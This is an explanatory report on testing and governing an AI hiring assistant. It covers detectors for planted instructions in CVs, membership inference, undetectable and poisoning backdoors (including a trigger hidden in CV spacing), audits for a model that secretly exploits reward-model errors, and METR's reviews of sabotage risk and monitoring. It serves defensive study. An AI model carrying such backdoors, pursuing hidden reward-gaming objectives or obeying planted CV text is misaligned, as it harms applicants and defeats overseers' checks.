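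### What the limits leave open

The company can partly limit how much one CV affects the ranking by having the model score each CV separately and ordinary software sort the scores. A misleading CV could then raise its own applicant to first place, but it could push each other applicant down by at most one place. If the model reads all forty CVs together, one CV could change the whole order.

No such rule limits an error that the model repeats on every CV. For example, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models favour CVs they wrote over those written by people, even when the quality is the same. Their measure of this bias ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across major models. An applicant who used the same model as the company would have an advantage, and every invitation would still go to a valid address and fall within the daily limit.

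The ban on automatic rejection also does not guarantee that a recruiter reads every application. If a recruiter reads only the top ten of forty, the ranking has in practice rejected the other thirty, although no one recorded a rejection. Six months after the vacancy closes, the software deletes their entries. The company could have the software add five of the thirty at random to the recruiter's list, which would give each a one-in-six chance of being read. It could also have the software prevent a vacancy from closing until a recruiter has opened every application, but the software cannot make the recruiter read them carefully.

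The limits also don't restrict what the written reasons say, because those are free text. Karvonen and Marks' tests showed that such reasons can leave out a bias that changed the decision.

### Does human review correct the ranking?

Evidence from recruitment suggests that human review removes only some of the bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidates whom an algorithm recommended with those whom recruiters selected after seeing the recommendations. On the study's measure of gender fairness (higher is better), the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the recruiters' selections from them scored about 0.8. The candidates recruiters found through their own searches were a fairer group still, and combining the two methods gave the fairest result. This is a reason to let recruiters look beyond the assistant's list. But the figures cover only gender and do not show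 whether recruiters would correct a bias against career breaks, particularly when each ranking comes with a plausible explanation.

Research on other AI agents suggests that review will be weaker in daily use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that failures in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the action would do. Some reports involved both. Incident reports can't show how often review works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust.

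Better approval prompts should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie approval to an action's specific effects. Agents using these designs completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, but the approvers were simulated. In the paper's simulations of approver fatigue, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. For the recruitment company, that supports saving recruiters' attention for rejections and the order of the shortlist.

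An approval must also apply to one exact action. Dongol proves that permission to use a tool once can let data leak, because the model may use it for a different message from the one the person had in mind. Approving the exact contents prevents the leak, unless the attacker can also observe the timing. A recruiter should therefore approve "reject applicant 4127 for vacancy 12", and the software should refuse to apply that approval to anyone else.

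The company can measure whether its reviewers pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists suitable evidence, including how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting proposals with deliberate errors and having the software block them from taking effect. If recruiters confirm most rejections within four seconds and miss half of the planted errors, the system is in effect rejecting applicants automatically.

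### Checks by a model and checks by code

The company may want a second model to look for suspicious text in CVs or judge whether the reasons support a score. Such a check is a steering control that can both miss real problems and flag harmless material, so it has two error rates. On the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o, the detector PromptGuard 2 reduced the attack success rate only from 37.8 to 27.2 per cent. ProtectAI's detector reduced it to 0.9 per cent, but it had trouble telling helpful instructions from hostile ones. With that detector, the agent completed none of the tasks even when there was no attack, compared with 53.3 per cent without the detector. GPT-4o is an old model, but these errors come mainly from the detectors.

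Even a much better detector would wrongly flag some honest applicants. Suppose 50 of the company's 5,000 CVs contain planted instructions, and a detector finds 99 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It would flag about 50 hostile CVs and about 50 honest ones. A flag should therefore send the CV to a person and never lower its score. Willison calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in security, because an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1 per cent.

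| Question | Who answers it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recipient an applicant on record? | Code | It is the wrong applicant |
| Have fewer than 30 invitations gone out in 24 hours? | Code | All of them are wrong |
| Did a recruiter's login record the rejection? | Code | The recruiter did not read the application |
| Does the CV contain text addressed to the assistant? | Second model | It misses some and flags honest applicants |
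| Do the reasons support the score? | Second model | It shares the first model's bias |

The last risk is greatest if both models come from the same provider, since they may have learned from much of the same data. Some products have features of both kinds of check. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a policy engine that compares an agent's proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. The engine runs outside the agent, but it presumably needs a model to interpret such rules, so a deployer should ask for its error rates.

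Code applies the same checks every time, but only the checks that someone programmed. It fails if the rule is wrong, if the program has a bug, or if a colleague adds a second mail tool without the counter. The company can test for these failures without using the model, by asking the sending program for a 31st invitation, an invitation to an unknown applicant number and a rejection without a recruiter's login, and confirming that it refuses all three.

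## What can tests establish about training data that cannot be inspected?

The recruitment company has to test its assistant to find out whether the rankings are fair and whether somebody planted a trigger in the training data. Tests can address whether a particular text was in the training data and what the model does because of that data. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the other, because a document can be in the training data without having caused an answer that matches it.

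### Looking for one text

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data by measuring how the model responds to it. The company may want to use it to check whether the provider collected the hiring policies on its careers page. It also needs to check whether the CVs it uses for testing have leaked into the training data, because the assistant might then do better on them than on new CVs.

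The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict:

ℓ(x) = −(1/T) ∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the text, T its number of tokens and θ the weights. Training lowers the loss on the texts it includes, so a low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason such simple tests raise so many false alarms. For example, a standard equal-opportunities statement has a low loss even if the company's own copy was never in the corpus. The test can also miss texts that were in the corpus, such as an unusual CV whose loss is still high after training.

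Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for difficulty with a method called LiRA. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and compares the loss of the model under test with both groups:

Λ(x) = p(ℓ | trained with x) / p(ℓ | trained without x)

If a model's loss on a text is much more likely among models trained with the text than among models trained without it, that is evidence that the text was included. In large models, the losses of the two groups usually overlap too much to provide such evidence. Suppose the average loss is 3.00 without the text and 2.98 with it, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the model under test has a loss of 2.95, lower than either average, the ratio of the two likelihoods is only about 1.4.

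For several years it was unclear whether membership inference failed on language models because researchers could run only weak methods. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the probability that a test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When the models saw each text once, as is common in pretraining, the best result for the attack LiRA was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters. On the largest model, its result was 0.553.

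More computing power would not have helped much, since doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the score by 0.2 per cent. Repetition mattered more, as the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the data. So a text that appears on hundreds of websites is probably easier to detect than a policy that appears on one.

The models in this experiment were much smaller than commercial ones, so the scores don't carry over directly. An outsider also cannot run LiRA on a commercial model, because that would mean training dozens of similar models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes this retraining as the main obstacle to routine use of the stronger tests. Tests that need less computation often do no better than guessing. Some papers reported scores of about 0.8 for them, but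 those papers compared texts written before the model's cut-off date with texts written afterwards, which a test can tell apart by vocabulary alone.

### Why a positive result is not proof

Suppose a test reports that the company's hiring policy was in the training data. To convince a court or the provider, the company would have to show that the test rarely gives this result by mistake. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, define the relevant error rate as

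false-positive rate = Pr(the test reports x | the model was trained without x)

The probability is defined over repeated training runs. The company cannot estimate it, or measure a document's effect on an answer, because it cannot retrain the provider's model without the text.

Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to test documents written after the model's cut-off date, but this brings back the problem of dates. Another is to use unpublished drafts of the same document, which the provider cannot have collected. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. If job boards quoted the company's policy, the model may predict the published version more easily than the draft even if the company's page was not in its training data.

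Even a known false-positive rate can mislead when few of the tested texts were in the training data, as with the detector for hostile CVs. If the provider collected 100 of the company's 1,000 old pages, a test that detects 5 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would report 5 pages correctly and 9 by mistake. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wrapper for existing tests that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported texts. It could make the list more trustworthy, but it cannot supply evidence that the underlying test misses. If the calibration texts differ systematically from the company's, the objection about dates also applies.

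### Markers placed in advance

A data owner can avoid the need for retraining by adding something random to a text before anyone collects it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. The recruitment company could do the same on its careers page and keep a dated record of the draw. Later it would measure the model's loss on the page with the real number and with 9,999 other random numbers. If the model never saw the page, the real number is just one of 10,000 and has no reason to come first. In general, if the owner draws the marker at random from N possibilities, then

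Pr(the real marker ranks in the top k | the model never saw it) ≤ k/N

With N = 10,000 and k = 1, the chance of a false accusation is at most 0.01 per cent, regardless of which model the provider trained or how. The proof fails if the company picks the number after training, or if the number also appears elsewhere.

A marker that doesn't rank highly doesn't prove that the page was absent from the training data, because a model trained on the page once may not have retained the number. The test also requires the model's probability for text the company supplies, which closed services often don't return. Markers are still useful in the company's own test CVs. If a later model turns out to have memorized the markers, the company should replace those CVs.

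Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. An owner can watermark a text by writing a hidden statistical pattern into it, and later test for the pattern. Or the owner can get the model to reproduce a long passage, as researchers did with *Harry Potter*. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it, so failing to extract the hiring policy would not predict the result of a membership inference test.

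### Proof from the provider

A provider could also prove what it trained on. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss "verifiable delegation" in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Under this approach, whoever trains a model also produces a mathematical proof that they followed an agreed procedure. A customer can check the proof with far less computation than repeating the training would take.

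Such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in them. The customer could supply these numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, which is a serious problem when the training already costs many millions. The method suits a customer who specifies the training and only rents the computers, but the recruitment company buys a finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave for future work the case in which the provider designs the training. Even a valid proof would only tie the weights to a particular dataset, and somebody would still have to examine that dataset to learn what it contains about hiring.

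### What a clean test run allows

The company can learn much more about the assistant's behaviour, because it can run as many tests as it likes. Suppose it sends n test CVs and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

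If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the company can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, or 5 of its 5,000 applicants a year. If a vendor sold the same assistant to forty such companies, the same result would be consistent with up to 200 failures a year among their 200,000 applicants. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the company makes its 3,000 CVs by producing 100 small variations on each of 30 originals, it may learn little more than it would from 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10 per cent if none fails. The calculation also assumes that the company recognises every failure. If its checker notices only half of them, the bound doubles.

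The test CVs must also resemble the ones the assistant will receive. A bound based on last year's applicants for office jobs is weak evidence for warehouse vacancies.

### Rare triggers

Random testing fails almost completely against a backdoor. If one CV in a million contains the trigger phrase, the chance that 3,000 random CVs include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent

The company would need about three million CVs for a 95 per cent chance. The bound of 0.1 per cent would still be correct for ordinary applicants. But an attacker who knows the phrase will put it in a CV on purpose, so its frequency among past applicants doesn't predict how often it will appear in future.

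Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same problem for a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of customers, but it can't learn from that sample how the classifier handles very rare inputs. A dishonest supplier could then sell a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the bank always approves the loan.

Choosing a phrase to test is difficult, but once the company suspects one, it can insert that phrase into thirty ordinary CVs and compare the scores with those of the originals.

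### Changing one detail at a time

The same comparison can test for bias. The hiring studies described earlier used paired tests, in which two copies of a CV differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, so other differences between applicants don't affect the result.

Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the first version gets an interview, and c the number in which only the second does. The estimated effect of the name and its standard error are

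difference = (b − c)/n, standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the system favours the first name in 60 of 2,000 pairs and the second in 40. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of just under 1 point. If the company instead compared two separate groups of 2,000 applicants, with about 30 per cent invited in each, the margin would be nearly 3 points. The company would need about eight times as many CVs for the same precision.

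The average difference can hide a problem when opposite effects cancel out. If each name does better in 150 pairs, the average difference is zero, even though the decision differed in 15 per cent of pairs. Some of those differences may be due to chance, so the company should include some pairs of identical CVs to measure how often the decision changes by chance alone.

A name can suggest age, class or region as well as ethnicity, so the test needs many names for each group. The effect of a career break is harder to isolate, because adding a two-year break to a CV either removes two years of experience or makes the career start two years earlier. The company can test both versions, and if the score falls in both, the break itself is the more likely explanation.

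Paired tests need only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. They measure what the finished assistant does, whatever the cause. The company can check whether an effect comes from its own policies by removing them and repeating the test. However, the earlier experiments on anti-bias instructions show that a bias may appear only when the prompt contains realistic detail. The main limitation is that a paired test can only find the effects of things the company thought to change.

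### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors have triggers that cannot be found just by searching harder. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If tiny details of the input form a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

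A tester with black-box access would then find it as hard to find a single input that triggers the backdoor as to forge a digital signature, and catching one such input wouldn't help them make another. The proof concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, but a CV can serve as an analogy. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, which an applicant could encode in a CV as 512 choices between one space and two.

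The company could defeat that particular trick by using software to standardise the spacing in each CV before the model reads it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence, which adds random noise to every input. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the defence can plan for it. A little further training won't reliably help either, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

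An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for two simple kinds of model. The attacker runs the standard training method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Under certain mathematical assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even given the weights and all the training data. Publishing the corpus would therefore not expose the tampering in these models. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for large language models, whose training is much more complicated.

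### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 change this

These proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. The signature construction needs a secure signature scheme. One white-box construction relies on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. In 2026, AI systems produced several results that could in principle undermine such assumptions.

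In November, Anthropic released an algorithm for quantum computers that attacks lattices with a special algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that other results in the same release strengthen the case for their security. The backdoor proof appears to rest on unstructured lattices, so the new attack probably leaves it intact. The attack is also impractical against deployed systems because, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), it gains its advantage only on structures much larger than the ones in use.

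The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not invalidate the backdoor proofs. The hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it, as did an algorithm that OpenAI announced on 26 October. The backdoor proofs require only that no algorithm solves the underlying problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. CIRG does mention slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's result.

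On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but reported that the American post-quantum standards are unaffected. If one of the weak algorithms is a signature scheme, a backdoor built on it might become detectable, but an attacker could use a different scheme, because the construction works with any secure one. The announcements do not mention sparse PCA. The company should therefore keep assuming that undetectable backdoors are possible.

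### What an outsider can plant

The undetectable constructions require an attacker who controls the training or the weights. The recruitment company must also consider an outsider who can only add documents to the corpus, as in the experiments with 250 planted texts. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what such an attacker can do when the model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from examples labelled as triggered or not.

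If the model learned the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use such training to install a signature check that only the attacker can satisfy.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. With the simpler key, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. With the other key, which made learning the rule as hard as solving a lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

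The defender in the proof has the weights and a representative set of labelled examples of the trigger. Getting these examples is often the hard part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the planted texts to a secret rule in other ways. The result is most useful after an incident. If the company ran a downloadable model and had collected fifty CVs that raised their own ranks, it might be able to work out the rule behind them.

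### Scanners that need the weights

Scanners look for triggers that nobody has yet reported. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, published in 2026, relies on models' tendency to memorise the planted examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention. It requires no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

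The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. It offers no guarantee, and because it is designed mainly for fixed phrases, triggers that depend on meaning are harder for it to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The texts were only 30 tokens long, so a larger sample might do better.

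Another approach, trigger inversion, searches for a phrase that makes the model give the same fixed answer to many unrelated prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, rates how suspicious a model is by the success rate of the best phrase. The report also tests backdoors that need two triggers at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. By analogy, scanning the model alone could miss a backdoor that depends on wording in the recruitment company's own prompt, so the company should scan with that prompt in place.

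Researchers can also look for signs that a backdoor is active without knowing the trigger phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect imminent bad behaviour almost perfectly in models with known backdoors. An attacker might defeat such a classifier by training the backdoor to avoid it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Those features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

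All these scanners require access to the model's weights or internal activity. A company that uses a closed model can only ask the provider whether it has run a scanner, on which version of the model, and how many planted backdoors the scanner found in trials.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Training can hide an unwanted objective as well as a trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover such an objective. They trained a model to get high scores by exploiting supposed errors in reward models, the programs that rate answers during post-training. For example, the model had learned that reward models favoured recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

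Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data identified the objective. Their methods included analyzing the model's internal activity, searching the training data and writing prompts designed to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not identify the objective.

One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate for audits. The results suggest that access matters, and the deployer of a closed model has access similar to that of the team that failed. Even a company that downloads the weights usually lacks the training data, which the successful teams could search. The auditors also knew they were looking for something, whereas a deployer has to decide whether an audit is worth the cost.

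### Outside reviews of the provider's evidence

If a deployer can't get the access it needs, it can look for an outside reviewer who has it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risk from its own models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received unredacted material and reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR judged that the second version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

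METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extends these reviews to more than one company in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also states whether the companies withheld anything that mattered to the conclusions. Without such a statement, an outsider cannot tell whether a redacted report leaves out trade secrets or bad news.

METR's October 2026 review shows why this access is valuable. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR came to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.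 A deployer who had read only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

Even providers don't yet regard what they can learn from a model's internals as conclusive. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

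These reviews concern severe misbehaviour by AI agents. They don't examine whether a model marks down applicants with career breaks, so the recruitment company cannot use them in place of its own paired tests. The table lists the claims the company could make about its assistant and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Access needed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A particular long passage was in the training data | Prompts and answers | Strong if the model reproduces it; a failure to do so proves little |
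| A particular ordinary text was in the training data | The model's probabilities, and reference models for the stronger tests | Weak, often close to guessing |
| A page with a random marker was in the training data | The model's probabilities for supplied text, and a marker placed before collection | Strong if the marker ranks at the top; a low rank proves little |
| The provider trained the model on a stated dataset | A proof of training from the provider | Strong in principle, but too costly for large models so far |
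| The assistant fails in at most 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases | Prompts and answers, with 3,000 independent clean tests | Strong for similar cases and the same version |
| Changing the name has little effect on decisions | Prompts and answers for paired CVs | Strong for the names and vacancies tested |
| The model has no backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase | Weights | Moderate; scanners find many such triggers but miss some |
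| The model has no hidden objective | Weights, and preferably the training data | Limited; auditors have succeeded in controlled trials |
| The model has no backdoor of any kind | No known level of access is enough | None that would justify the claim |

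## How is the evidence kept valid when prompts, documents and models change?

The recruitment company may have good evidence that its assistant fails in at most 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases, but the assistant it tested will soon change. Recruiters will ask for a new line in the system prompt, hiring policies will expire, and the provider will retire the model. The company needs to know which test results each change affects. It also needs records that let it explain an answer months later, when an applicant complains.

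### Why a result covers only one version

An answer depends on the context and the weights, but also on the software that assembles the context and on settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A test samples answers from one combination of these. After any of them changes, the old result is only a prediction about an untested system.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding tool worse in March and April 2026 without altering the model's weights. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a new line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic then removed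 prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt.

Small drops in accuracy are easy to miss without many test cases. If the recruitment assistant handles 90 per cent of test cases correctly, the company needs about 1,800 cases per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 87 per cent. The company needs fewer if it runs the same cases through both versions.

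The company can choose which tests to repeat based on what changed. If it edits the policy on referees, it can rerun the questions about referees and a sample of the others, since a new passage may displace an old one in the search results. If it switches to a new model, it needs to rerun all the tests of the assistant's answers. But the tests of the program that sends invitations stay valid, because that program enforces its limits whatever the model produces.

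### One complete record

Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, recommends logging the prompt version, the model identifier, the input and the output, plus any instructions the provider adds. An application with retrieval and tools needs a longer record. This invented example covers one score:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 88213, 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC, recruiter account 17 |
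| Model | Requested: claude-opus-4-5-20251101; reported in the reply: the same |
| Route | Anthropic's own interface, no reseller |
| Settings | API version 2023-06-01, temperature 0, at most 800 tokens of output |
| Fine-tuning | None |
| System prompt | Version 23, hash 9f2c41, approved by the head of recruitment on 2 October |
| User input | "Score applicant 4127 for vacancy 12 and give reasons" |
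| Retrieved text | Index of 11 October; career breaks policy, version 4, passage 2; scoring policy, version 7, passage 1 |
| Tool calls | Applicant look-up, program version 3.1; full text of the CV it returned |
| Stored memory | None loaded |
| Output | Score 71, with the full text of the reasons |
| Software checks | Quoted sentences found in the cited passages; no invitation requested |
| Human decision | Recruiter 17 opened the application at 10:51 and shortlisted the applicant |
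| Deletion date | Six months after the vacancy closes |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, so editing the prompt changes its hash. The company must also keep the old prompts and policies, because a version number is useless once someone has overwritten the file it refers to.

The record includes the full output because rerunning the request may produce a different one, even at temperature 0. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that providers process many customers' requests together, and these requests slightly affect one another's calculations. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Eventually the company will be unable to rerun the request at all. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the model in the example retires on 22 January 2027, and the API version of 21 October 2026 no longer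 accepts a temperature setting.

The company cannot log the provider's hidden instructions, safety filters or serving software unless the provider reports them. The log has a deletion date because it holds applicants' personal data. After that date, the company can still show how the assistant performed in tests, but it can no longer reconstruct this answer.

### The Grok incidents

Two incidents in 2025 involved the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the editor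 had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

In July, the changes came from xAI's own updates. Over the weekend of 4 July, the company added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Late on 7 July, an update to other code also brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI said the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). eWeek reported that Grok had also insulted Turkey's president, and that Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation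 and a court restricted access to the chatbot's content. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

Publishing the prompt let journalists see the July wording and when it appeared, but it didn't prevent the change. Anyone watching only the published prompt would probably have missed the instructions that came in through other code. A public prompt also doesn't show which version produced a particular answer. After the May incident, Grok generated text questioning the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorised change was responsible. A record like the one above would have helped xAI answer that question.

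Publication also let outsiders see later repairs. xAI changed the prompts again on 15 July after finding that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, searched for what xAI or Musk had said (Willison, 2025). Three days earlier, Musk had written that hours of work on the prompt had failed because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). His explanation fits the evidence on inherited influences, but he was promoting xAI's next model in the same post.

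The recruitment company can guard against both kinds of change with a software check. Just before each request, the software calculates the hash of the complete system prompt and blocks the request unless the hash is on an approved list. The check works only if no single person can edit both the prompt and the list.

### Prompts as shared public documents

Review within one organisation may still leave out the people whom a prompt affects. Mushkani proposes that public bodies keep their prompts in a shared, versioned repository called a Prompt Commons. Each entry would name the group that wrote it, the place it concerns, the value it is meant to promote and every later change. The repository could run under one of three sets of rules:

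- In an open repository, any registered contributor can propose a prompt, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe content.
- In a curated repository, a maintainer reviews each prompt, and each release must represent a minimum range of groups and places.
- In a repository with vetoes, designated organisations can also block a prompt until a review with a fixed deadline.

In a pilot, community groups in a large North American city wrote 443 prompts, which Mushkani expanded to 3,317 by paraphrase and other methods. One model judged 50 short cases about streets and public space. It chose a compromise in 12 cases when given a prompt written by one author, and in 24 to 26 cases when given prompts from the repository. Twelve raters from six groups rated the answers an average of 4.35 out of 7 for the single author's prompt and 5.48 for the repository with vetoes.

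The pilot supports the claim that who writes the prompt affects the answers, but it is small, and a compromise is not always the better decision. The proposal's repair times, which averaged 30.5 hours in the open repository and 5.6 hours with vetoes, are weaker evidence because Mushkani used invented incidents and an assumed workflow.

Publishing prompts can also help people manipulate the system. An applicant who knows the recruitment assistant's exact criteria could write a CV to match them. Mushkani suggests publishing a prompt's author, licence and change history but letting only authorised reviewers read the prompt itself. The recruitment company could do this and give an outside group, such as a disability organisation, the right to delay a change to the scoring instructions.

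### Fixed versions and retirement dates

A model can change even when a company has full control of its own prompt. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the June version responded less well to requests to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, so an update could help one application and harm another.

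Providers now let customers request a fixed version of a model, but only until the provider retires it. The table draws on policies published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

| Provider | Choice of version | Published notice or lifetime | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed versions | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
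| Anthropic | Fixed versions with an earliest retirement date | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google | Fixed versions, or an alias that always points to the latest stable model | A retirement date for each version | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Fixed versions or automatic updates | An 18-month lifecycle for generally available models; 30 days' notice for previews | Automatic upgrade on standard deployments |

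The stated minimums are not always reliable. OpenAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on 14 January 2027, with three months' notice from 14 October 2026, and doesn't explain why they get less than six. Providers can also shorten the minimum. In late 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered at least six months' notice for most models. The minimum is now 60 days. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages, so the company has to check the schedule of the platform it uses.

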